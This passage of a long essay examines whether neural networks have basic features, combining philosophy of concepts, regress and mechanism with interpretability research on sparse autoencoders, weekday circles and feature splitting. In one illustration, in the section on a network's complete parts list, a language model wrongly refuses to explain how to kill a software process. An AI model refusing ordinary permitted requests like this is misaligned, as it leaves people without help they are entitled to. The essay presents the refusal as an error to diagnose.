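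"Horse" is elementary here only in that no other word defines it. Its detector might need many layers of computation, so a feature at the bottom of the order of content can be far from the bottom of the computational order. Harnad also denies that the detector has a meaning of its own. A name that merely appears whenever a horse is present belongs to an "inert taxonomy" until it can combine with other names into statements. His chain of definitions therefore ends in something without meaning, which contradicts the premise in Smith's regress argument that only further meaningful features can explain a meaning.

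An image classifier receives pixels, which are fairly close to Harnad's sensory patterns. A language model trained only on text receives numbered word fragments, which are the kind of symbols he wanted to avoid. A researcher can still trace the model's Arabic feature back to the fragments that activate it, and the explanation will stop there. But on Harnad's view those fragments wouldn't give the feature its meaning, because nothing connects them to the world.

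### Husserl's objection to similarity

Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901) contains an argument that would pose a problem for learned detectors. Husserl was attacking the empiricist theory of abstraction, in which people form general concepts by noticing how things are similar and ignoring how they differ. For example, a child who sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle could form the concept of red from the first two and the concept of a triangle from the last two.

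Husserl replied that every object belongs to many "circles of similars". The red triangle is in one circle with the red square and in another with the green triangle, and defenders of the theory have to explain what distinguishes the circles. If they say that the members of one circle are alike in colour, they use the concept of colour, which the theory was supposed to explain. If they say that the members' similarity resembles other similarities the child has noticed, they must say in what respect those similarities are alike, and the same question recurs without end. Jerry Fodor made the related argument in *Concepts* (1998) that the idea of similar contents presupposes the idea of identical contents.

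The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images, carry out this kind of abstraction. Many of them contain max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring readings. If four neighbouring edge detectors give 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the unit passes on 0.9. It would do the same if the 0.9 had come from any of the other three, so its output doesn't show exactly where the edge is. If Buckner is right, Husserl's objection seems to apply to these networks too. Each layer would find similarities among the similarities found by the layer before, and the network would end up with something triangle-like but never the concept of a triangle.

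One proposed remedy combines a network that learns from similarities with a separate language of thought, which contains discrete symbols and the means to combine them using "not", "all", "some" and "the same as". As the network learns about cats, its state settles towards a stable region, and once it is close enough it triggers the symbol CAT. The state causes this directly, without the network inferring the symbol from anything.

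The regress threatens an explanation of how the network works less than it threatens a theory of concepts. Suppose a detector measures how red the pixels inside a shape are and ignores the shape. It gives the same reading for the red square and the red triangle. The detector's weights make the two count as similar in colour, and nothing in the network needs to represent colour as the respect in which they are similar. The hybrid stops the regress in the same way, since only a causal link connects the network to the symbol. If a causal link can end the regress there, it can also end it at a pooling unit.

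Husserl's objection still has some force in logic. "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat" imply that Tom is a mammal, but it is unclear what follows if Tom is 0.8 cat-like. A network with only graded similarities might therefore lack concepts in this stricter sense, even though an explanation of its cat detector would come to an end.

### Simple concepts and the problem of colour

Smith likens the picture of one direction per feature to logical atomism, the view that analysing our statements far enough would reveal simple elements from which all other elements are built. Bertrand Russell presented this view in his lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918). His examples of simple elements included momentary patches of colour. When an audience member raised the matter, he granted that analysis might go on forever, though he didn't believe that it did.

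Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that analysis must end. If a name stood for something complex, a statement containing it would make sense only if the parts of that thing were suitably arranged. Whether the statement made sense would then depend on whether a second statement, about that arrangement, was true, and the second statement would have to make sense first. Wittgenstein concluded that some names must stand for simple objects, although the book gives no examples.

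He also required the most basic statements, which he called elementary, to be independent of one another. Each could be true or false regardless of the others, so two allowed four combinations and three allowed eight. A list of features looks much the same, since any of them can be present or absent.

Colours don't fit this scheme. "This point is red" and "this point is green" seem as simple as statements get, but they can't both be true of the same point at the same time, so they allow only three combinations of true and false. In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein inferred that statements about colour aren't elementary and that a full analysis would show the contradiction between them. Frank Ramsey objected in a 1923 review that the analysis would leave a similar problem unsolved. If colours are motions of particles, for example, one still has to explain why a particle can't have two velocities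 at once.

Wittgenstein returned to the problem in *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), where he decided that statements of degree can't be broken down into statements about single units. He argued that "it has two units of brightness" can't mean "it has one unit and it has one unit", because saying the same thing twice adds nothing. If the two units are different, we could ask which of them a thing with only one unit has, and that question is absurd. He concluded that elementary statements can exclude one another after all. Soon afterwards he compared statements of degree to the marks on a ruler. When we find that something is five inches long, we also find that it isn't four or six, so we apply the whole scale at once.

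A network can have scales of this kind. In the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder, the blue and red latents pointed in opposite directions along one axis, and an activation can't extend both ways at once. A list with separate entries for blue and red would omit that they exclude each other. Another network might use two unrelated directions for red and green, with the exclusion in weights that never activate both for the same point. Both cases suggest that part of what makes a feature stand for a colour is how it relates to other features, which a list of features with separate meanings omits. Neither case refutes the strong feature hypothesis, because it doesn't require features to be independent.

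In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein questioned the idea of absolute simplicity. A chessboard can be said to consist of 32 white and 32 black squares, or of the colours black and white and the pattern of a grid. He thought it made no sense to ask which parts were simple without first saying what one meant by "simple".

### Where a science stops asking

Biologists rarely wait to find absolutely simple parts before they explain something. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes what happens when the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises. The change in charge pushes on a coiled part of a protein, the coil rotates, a channel opens and sodium ions flow into the cell. The opening of the channel is part of the voltage change, which is part of chemical signalling between cells, which is part of most larger mechanisms in the nervous system.

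Such a hierarchy "bottoms out" in whatever components a scientist or field accepts as unproblematic for its purposes. The stopping point differs between fields and can change over time. When Machamer, Darden and Craver were writing, molecular neurobiologists usually stopped at molecules and ions that fit together, bond or diffuse. They seldom went on to the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond, though a problem might one day require them to.

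The levels are also local to a mechanism. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, point out that it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than a horse in general, because levels relate the components of a mechanism to the whole. They leave open whether every hierarchy of mechanisms has a bottom level, but note that quantum mechanics may favour a bottom level. Below a certain scale there may be no distinct objects with definite locations to serve as parts. Explanation by parts would then have a lowest level for lack of suitable parts, whether or not reality had one.

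Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Researchers who make this assumption see a problem when one sparse autoencoder divides the same activations more finely than another. If no division is uniquely correct, one autoencoder may be better for controlling a model's outputs and another for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

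This is a persuasive account of why researchers can stop at different depths, but it is less clear that nested mechanisms explain much about dictionaries of different sizes. A latent for greyhounds covers fewer inputs than a latent for dogs, but it is not a working part of that latent in the way a sodium channel is a working part of a nerve cell. Williams and colleagues' second idea, explanatory pluralism, fits this case better. It allows scientists to use several models that cut across one another without being nested.

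Under this kind of pluralism, a researcher's purpose can determine which question to ask about a network, but the answer can still be wrong. The network described earlier has directions for three colours and three shapes, and the autoencoder learned nine latents for their combinations. The blue-square latent may be all that someone needs to find pictures of blue squares. But if a researcher weakens the network's blue direction, its responses to blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles will all change together. Treating the nine latents as unrelated gives no reason to expect this. Povich and Craver discuss a test that uses such interventions, in which something is a component of a mechanism if one can change the whole's behaviour by changing the part, and the part's activity by changing what the whole does. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, since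 the walls around an engine's pistons matter even though they don't change as the engine runs.

### Reality without a bottom

Even if a science always stops explaining at some level, there may be levels below it. In *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, Schaffer (2003) argues that nobody has good evidence that matter has smallest parts. He takes the case for smallest parts to assume that physics will one day be complete, that the complete theory will describe particles, and that those particles will have no parts. He doubts all three assumptions. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that most of the underlying principles had probably been established, but physicists have since found layer after layer of new structure. A complete theory might also describe fields instead of particles. If it did describe particles, they could still have parts that the theory didn't need to include.

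Schaffer illustrates the last possibility with Blaise Pascal's idea that every piece of matter contains a miniature universe, whose own matter contains smaller universes, and so on without end. If the same laws held at every level, physicists could complete their theory even though there was no smallest thing. Schaffer calls divisions "boring" when the wholes already fix what their parts are like. He therefore distinguishes a bottom level of parts from a supervenience base, which is a set of facts that fixes all the others. Reality could have a supervenience base without having any smallest parts.

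Cameron (2008), in *Turtles All the Way Down*, asks why we should think that dependence has to end. An infinite series can be harmless. For example, the set containing only Socrates depends on Socrates, the set containing only that set depends on the first set, and so on forever, but every set in the series ultimately depends on Socrates. Philosophers worry about a series in which there is nothing that everything else ultimately depends on. If a table depends on its parts, those parts depend on their own parts, and so on forever, it seems that nothing could exist in the first place.

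Cameron finds this thought appealing but considers the usual arguments for it weak. The phrase "in the first place" suggests an order in time, but a table and its parts can exist at the same moment. Insisting that the series as a whole must depend on something doesn't help either, because that thing could start another endless series. Cameron believes in a lowest level because it would give all dependent things a common explanation. Without a lowest level, each of them would have an explanation, but nothing would explain them all. He takes this as a reason to think our world has a lowest level, not as proof that every possible world does. By contrast, *Indefinitely Descending Ground* (Bohn, 2018) gives reasons to think that dependence in fact has no lowest level.

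Philosophers call a regress vicious if it counts against the theory that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes a regress that is itself the fault from one that only reveals some other fault in the theory. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023) complain that people who appeal to vicious regresses often assert without argument that the regresses are vicious.

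Cameron's contrast between explaining each thing and explaining all of them gives a workable test of whether a regress of features is vicious. If someone asks why a direction stands for Arabic text, an answer that cites letter features is informative, even if those features need explaining too. But if someone asks how any activation in the network comes to stand for anything, an answer that always cites another activation that stands for something never addresses the question, however many steps it takes. Smith's question about how a feature understands a concept is of the second kind, so the regress is vicious as a reply to him, though the same chain of features may be a good reply to a narrower question.

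### A machine with a complete parts list

Engineers have a complete list of a neural network's parts, which physicists lack for the universe. The file for a trained network contains every weight, and the code specifies every operation. Together with the input, these determine every activation and output, apart from rounding differences between machines and any deliberate use of random numbers. They are therefore a supervenience base for what the network computes. The chips that run the network have smaller parts, perhaps without end, but the same network can run on different chips. Schaffer's reasons for doubt therefore don't apply to the network, because it has no deeper level of weights to discover.

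A network has finitely many parts and no loops, which also rules out a complication that Cameron points out. A series can have a lowest member that can't be reached in a finite number of steps. Suppose, for example, that each positive number depended on all the smaller ones, with zero at the bottom. There would always be more numbers between zero and any positive number, so nothing would depend on zero directly.

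The computation thus has a lowest level, but a useful explanation needn't reach it. Suppose a language model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process (stop a running program). The weights and the words of the request determine the refusal, and a log of every multiplication would be a complete account of it. But the programmer would learn much more from hearing that the request had activated a feature for violence. An engineer who wanted to correct the mistake might go a level lower, to find out why the word "kill" activated that feature in a question about software. Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of where explanations in biology stop applies here even though every part is known, because it never depended on ignorance of lower levels.

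The parts list gives less support to logical atomism. A weight of 0.37 can't be broken down further in the computation, but it isn't a simple concept, and the same number could appear in a chess network and a translation program. The list also leaves open whether a horse detector is about horses, which was Harnad's concern, and whether it amounts to a concept in Husserl's sense. A finite network must have some parts with no smaller computational parts, but none of them has to be a feature.

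## What would make a feature basic

Anyone who calls a feature basic needs a test for whether it is. Researchers have proposed several tests, and these can give different results for the same network, partly because some check whether a feature has parts while others check whether an explanation works without it.

### Canonical units

Many researchers hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. A set of features is canonical if it is unique (no other set would serve equally well), complete (it includes every feature that an explanation of the network needs) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones).

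A set can have some of these properties without the others. In the network with directions for three colours and three shapes, those six directions form a complete set, which is atomic if the colours and shapes have no parts of their own. Removing green would leave the set atomic but incomplete. The nine coloured shapes form a complete set that isn't atomic.

A smaller network shows how uniqueness can fail. Suppose it stores colour in one coordinate, with blue as 1 and red as −1, and shape in another, with square as 1 and circle as −1. The four possible pictures are then the corners of a square. We can describe each picture by its colour and shape, or by its position along the two diagonals. One diagonal runs from the red circle to the blue square and the other from the red square to the blue circle, so every picture lies on exactly one of them. Both descriptions use two directions and have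 no error.

Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find canonical units, partly because their meta-SAEs split many latents into further parts. They are also unsure whether such units exist. Peng and colleagues give conditions under which a decomposition is unique. But "atomic" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as dividing a feature.

### Statistical irreducibility

The most exact proposal uses probability. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to have several dimensions. They define a feature f as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set, and f is active on the inputs in that set. To see whether f divides, one may rotate and shift its values and then cut the list of coordinates into two parts, a and b:

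Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation (or a reflection) and c is a constant. Let p(a, b) be the probability of each pair of values when f is active. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes p either separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

It is a mixture if part of the probability lies where b is zero and the rest lies elsewhere:

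p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, and the two terms do not overlap. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of a place as a separable feature and the breed of a dog as a mixture, since a poodle isn't also a greyhound. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly. Latitude tells you something about longitude, for example, because nearly all the land at 45 degrees south is in South America or New Zealand. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that a gives about b under any rotation, so a low value means that the feature nearly separates. Their mixture index is

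M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all vectors v and constants c. For a feature in a plane, this amounts to drawing a narrow band across the plane so that it catches as many points as possible. The number ε sets the width of the band, and a high value of M means that the feature is close to being a mixture.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for irreducible features. Two perpendicular latents could describe any point on a circle, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE will tend to use many latents instead, each for a different arc, and latents for neighbouring arcs will have similar directions. The researchers grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters of similar directions and scored each cluster for irreducibility. One cluster responded to days of the week, which lay in calendar order around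 a circle, and it ranked 9th. Clusters with similar circles ranked 15th for years of the twentieth century and 28th for months.

If the weekday circle is irreducible, a base feature can be a plane. This would contradict the strong feature hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction, but not the idea of base features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built dictionaries whose atoms are multidimensional subspaces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary SAEs can also capture such a feature. A small group of latents may span the whole shape, or many latents may each cover a small region of it. In the second case, a researcher who looked at only one latent could easily mistake a fragment of a feature for a base feature.

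The definition has two weaknesses. The first is that it doesn't guarantee a unique reduction. The network with four pictures is reducible in two ways if the pictures are equally common: into colour and shape, which are independent, or into the diagonals, which never occur together.

A feature that takes only a few exact values also meets the mixture condition very easily. Suppose the seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. A line through any two corners would hold two sevenths of the probability, with the other five corners off it, so the formula would count the feature as a mixture. The softened index treats this case less strictly. With ε at 0.1, the heptagon scores 2/7, or about 0.29, which is close to the score of about 0.22 for a continuous ring. Whether "day of the week" is irreducible on the strict definition thus depends on whether the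 model also represents points on the circle between the days.

### Later work on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the time of day shifts a day's position on the circle. In the language model Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" fell on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" fell on the Tuesday side. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but found it was small. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as far as clock times did.

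Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these positions. They gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation along the circle, halfway to the neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. Small pushes in an early layer also had little effect near each of the seven days and much more between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state, and that days are discrete, so a feature such as colour might behave differently.

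Researchers also dispute what the circle is for. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They took this as evidence that such circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" for these tasks. But GPT-2 also has the circles, and it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

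Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does the sum by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Without them, accuracy at plain addition fell from 95% to 24%.

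These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the model's starting day. Replacing Monday with Thursday on the circle would change the answer whether the model then rotated around the circle or converted Thursday to a number and added. So the weekday circle may carry information the model needs without being the variable it calculates with. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was purely statistical and not based on interventions, so a feature can score well on it and still have no part in the step a researcher wants to explain.

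### Free variation and causal use

Under the test of free variation, features are basic if each can take any of its values whatever values the others take. Free variation resembles statistical independence, but it depends on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are. Suppose that, in the network with four pictures, blue squares and red circles each make up 40% of the data, and blue circles and red squares 10% each. Colour and shape still vary freely because all four combinations occur, but they are no longer independent, since 80% of blue things are square and only 20% of red things are. The definition of Engels and colleagues would then divide the feature along the diagonals instead of into colour and shape.

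By the test of causal use, a feature is basic if the network's circuits read it. A circuit reads a direction if its response depends only on the activation's component along that direction. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the two coordinates, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. It gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other three pictures. This neuron reads the diagonal that ends at the blue square. Another neuron might read only the first coordinate, colour.

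Causal use would then make both colour and the diagonal basic, though the diagonal is a sum of colour and shape. A feature is "basic" in this sense if an account of the computation has to mention it, even if it has parts. Usefully, researchers can check this by intervention, as Feucht and colleagues did. But the test gives no reason to expect a list of features in which none is a combination of others.

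### Shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then says, for each activation, which latents are active and how strongly. Over a large set of activations the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their estimates. The best SAE is then the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy, which is an application of the minimum description length principle. If L₀ latents are active on average, the dictionary has D entries and each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

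L₀(B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick one entry out of D. With a larger dictionary, fewer latents need to be active at once, but naming each one takes more bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical word fragment, the length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

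At the other extreme, the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 fragments. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than 1,405, which supports their point that the shortest description lies somewhere between the extremes, but the margin is much smaller. The SAE also has an advantage because it is allowed some error.

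Besides brevity, they require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without this, a person would have to understand every combination of latents, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has hundreds of millions of pairs alone.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used latents that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments of digits, and SAEs with fewer learned something close to whole digits. Strokes are a plausible level to stop at when breaking features down, because the same stroke can appear in several digits.

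The test also shows when a combination should have its own entry. Encoding whether a feature with probability p is present takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Suppose blue and square each appear in 10% of pictures. Separate entries for them take 2H(0.1), or 0.94 bits per picture. If colour and shape are independent, blue squares make up 1% of pictures. Using three entries, for blue squares, other blue things and other squares, takes H(0.01) + 2H(0.09), or 0.95 bits, so leaving out the blue-square entry is slightly better. If blue squares instead make up 8% of pictures, the three entries need only H(0.08) + 2H(0.02), or 0.69 bits, so the blue-square entry is worth having. A plain sparsity penalty would be lower with the three entries in both cases, because fewer are active at once.

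This is an improvement on sparsity alone, but the answer depends on the data as well as the network. With the same weights, a network would have a basic feature for blue squares on one collection of pictures and not on another. This dependence is reasonable in a convenient summary of activations, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the network itself is made of.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

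Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, devised an example in which the tests conflict more seriously. In his example, a language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all inside a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. The same subspace contains 50 directions for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction is a sum of the attribute directions, weighted by how much of each attribute the animal typically has.

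Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions. One might store the fact that elephants are afraid of mice. Other circuits read the attributes. One might connect furry animals in a room with allergies, and the circuits that deal with the size of a house or an economy might use the same size direction as the circuits for animals.

A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Suppose the direction for size is (1, 0), the direction for furriness is (0, 1), and the direction for elephant is (0.8, −0.6), meaning large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.8, −0.6). A circuit that reads the elephant direction gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, one that reads size gets 0.8, and one that reads furriness gets −0.6. All three values are correct, and all three matter to the computation. But if a researcher multiplies each direction by its value and adds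 the results, the total is (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the activation. Halving the values fixes the total, but then none of them matches what a circuit reads.

Researchers often assume, without noticing, that an activation is the sum of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. For example, a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, treated a network's features as an "overcomplete linear basis" for its activations. Bushnaq points out that this assumption doesn't follow from the claim that each feature is a single number which a circuit can read along a direction. In his example, every feature is such a number, but the features don't add up to the activation.

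Whichever dictionary we choose, at least one circuit is therefore complicated. If the entries are animals, the circuit about mice has one connection, to elephant, but the circuit about allergies has up to 1,000. If the entries are attributes, the allergy circuit is simple, but the mouse circuit has 50 connections. If the dictionary includes both animals and attributes, with all 1,050 entries at half strength, both circuits are complicated.

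The attributes are basic on the test of free variation, because one can set the 50 attributes to any values, and those values determine which animal it is. On the test of causal use, elephant is basic too, because the mouse circuit uses the elephant direction.

The other tests give different results from both. Describing an ordinary elephant by its animal entry takes about 7 + log₂ 1,000, or 17 bits, while sending 50 attribute values takes 350 bits, so the shortest description uses animals. The definition of Engels and colleagues would probably keep the 50-dimensional part whole. However it is split in two, the larger part has at least 25 dimensions, which should be enough to identify the animal and therefore determine the smaller part, so the two are far from independent. And if the animals are scattered fairly evenly, no thin slice contains many of them.

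### Whether the model has a notion of an elephant

Critics of the example replied that if a sum of attributes fully represents an elephant, the model has "no fundamental notion of an elephant", and the mouse circuit really detects something large, grey, mammalian and so on. One critic compared the elephant direction to a latent for red triangles, which a dictionary may contain even though red and triangle are the real units. On this view, a genuine elephant feature would be a label that stays the same whatever attributes the animal has. Without one, the model couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk from a rabbit of the same description.

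Bushnaq agrees that the model can't give an elephant arbitrary values for all its attributes and still represent it as an elephant, but says it can add a few. The sum of elephant and tiny still extends far along the elephant direction, because two unrelated directions in 50 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 1/√50, or 0.14. Any scheme that packs 1,000 features into 50 dimensions, even one with random directions, can represent only a handful at once without confusion. As a side effect, a cute rabbit comes out cuter than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone, but Bushnaq finds this unsurprising, since his own associations seem to work the same way.

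Further training raises a more searching objection. Suppose someone trained the model on a new fact about animals, such as how many points their names score in Scrabble, and the model added a 51st attribute for it. The old circuit about mice would keep reading the original 50 attributes, because nothing in the new training concerned mice, while circuits formed during the new training would read all 51. The old and new circuits would read different directions, so a researcher would be wrong to label both "elephant". If the model had a separate elephant label, both circuits would read it, so they would have something definite in common.

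Bushnaq agreed that an interpretability tool should not treat the two directions as one, but he argued that the same thing could happen in any model. Further training might shift an ordinary elephant direction slightly to reduce its overlap with new features, while old circuits continued to read the original direction. The size of the difference matters. If the Scrabble attribute has the same weight as each of the other 50, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of √(50/51), or about 0.99, and it seems pedantic to deny that both mean elephant. After 50 such additions, the similarity would be √(50/100), or about 0.71, and the critic would have a much better case for denying it.

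He also replied that we have no special reason to treat attributes as fundamental. Every feature is a combination of neurons, but that doesn't make neurons the right units for an explanation. If particular combinations of attributes have their own circuits, a description in attributes alone will obscure those circuits, just as a description in neurons would. This seems right about explanation, but it doesn't refute the critic, who can agree that the elephant direction is useful to mention while denying that it is indivisible.

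Bushnaq finally offered a modified example in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has its own random direction. The model would then have something like an elephant label, but he thought the trouble with dictionaries would remain. That depends on what the circuits read. If the mouse circuit reads the whole elephant direction, attributes included, it still has dozens of connections in any dictionary that lists attributes separately. If it reads only the label, a dictionary of 50 attributes and 1,000 labels can describe both kinds of circuit simply, which is the result the critic wanted.

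The example is invented, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models often work this way, reasoning that nothing forces different circuits to share one set of directions. The adding circuit in Llama-3.1-8B is modest evidence for this guess. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum by its position on several circles, including one that repeats every 10 numbers and another that distinguishes odd from even. A number's last digit determines whether it is odd, so these two features can't vary independently, but the model uses both. When they switched off the two neurons that compute oddness, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when they should have been even, or the reverse.

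If conflicts like this are common, researchers may be wrong to start by looking for a single dictionary of base features in the activations. Bushnaq suggests first dividing the network's weights into simple circuits, an approach known as parameter decomposition, and then seeing which directions each circuit reads and writes. In his example, this would find both the animals and the attributes, but researchers would have to give up the idea that a network's features add up to its activations.

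## Feature splitting and the decomposition of dictionary entries

One way to look for base features is to train increasingly large SAEs on the same activations. If a network's features have a lowest level, the latents might stop changing once the dictionary is large enough to hold every feature at that level. Researchers have instead found that larger dictionaries split the latents of smaller ones into more specific latents.

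### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 latents, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third, which the researchers could not explain at first, responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. The split between letters and digits made sense because of how the model reads text in fragments. Two digits in a row would normally form a single fragment, so a fragment made of digits is unlikely to be followed by another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent did much less than the letter latent to make the model predict a digit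 next.

Splitting can thus reveal real differences in what a model does. In the same experiment, a broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing made general next words such as "denominator" more likely, while a finer one for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting would end at the true features. But they found that the refinement was "more complex than a tree", because latents could merge as well as split between dictionary sizes.

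An unlimited dictionary could also have one latent for each training example, the extreme that Leo Gao described. A commenter on Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) pointed out that this would give perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. If decoder directions have length 1, the latent values on an input must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. They add up to exactly that length when a single latent points in the same direction as the activation, so no dictionary can reconstruct the activations with a smaller sum than one with a latent for every activation.

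A reply questioned whether an SAE's simple encoder could achieve this. Suppose a latent fires when an activation's projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9. An activation of length 1 must then be within 26 degrees of that direction to trigger it, while one of length 2 need only be within 63 degrees. A latent intended for one activation would therefore also fire on longer ones nearby. A TopK SAE that keeps only the largest projection can avoid this, because the largest projection is onto the direction closest in angle, whatever the activation's length. The extreme case is therefore possible for at least that design.

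### Why sparsity favours combinations

In Smith's example of coloured shapes, an SAE can use six latents with two active at a time, or nine with one active. If the shapes also come in three sizes, it can use nine latents with three active, or 27 with one active. In general, m properties with v values each need mv latents with m active, or vᵐ with one active. The number of combinations grows very quickly, but the sparsity penalty applies only to active latents, so it does not penalise a large dictionary for its size.

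Ayonrinde and colleagues give the saving for two features, A and B. With separate latents, the average number active is p(A) + p(B), where p is the probability that a feature is present. With a latent for A alone, another for B alone and a third for both together, it is

p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

This is lower if A and B ever occur together, even by chance. If A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

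The encoder can easily compute these three latents. Suppose blue and square are each 0 or 1. Another commenter on Till's post gave weights that amount to the following, with negative results replaced by zero:

blue only = blue − square

square only = square − blue

blue square = blue + square − 1

A blue square gives 0, 0 and 1, and a blue circle gives 1, 0 and 0. The subtraction prevents the separate latents from firing when the combined one does.

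Till's main concern was that combinations could displace rare features. Suppose an SAE has three latents, and the network has three features with perpendicular directions of length 1. If feature 3 is rare, the loss may be lower when the third latent stands for features 1 and 2 together. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 for each active latent and features 1 and 2 occur together on 9% of inputs, the combined latent lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. Leaving out feature 3 adds 1 in squared error each time it occurs but removes 0.1 in penalty, so it raises the average loss by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. The total loss is therefore lower without feature 3 if it occurs on fewer than 1% of inputs.

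A fourth latent would make room for feature 3 in this example. But Till argues that adding latents may not solve the problem in general, because features 1 and 2 can be present in different proportions. One latent could represent them in equal amounts, another with twice as much of feature 1, and so on. The extra latents in a larger dictionary could go to common blends before rare features.

### Stitching dictionaries together

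Some latents in a larger dictionary may divide what a smaller dictionary already contains, while others represent something it lacks. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one's reconstruction improved.

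If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented much the same information, which is now added twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would have taken far too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. They counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE. For two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, they used a threshold of 0.4.

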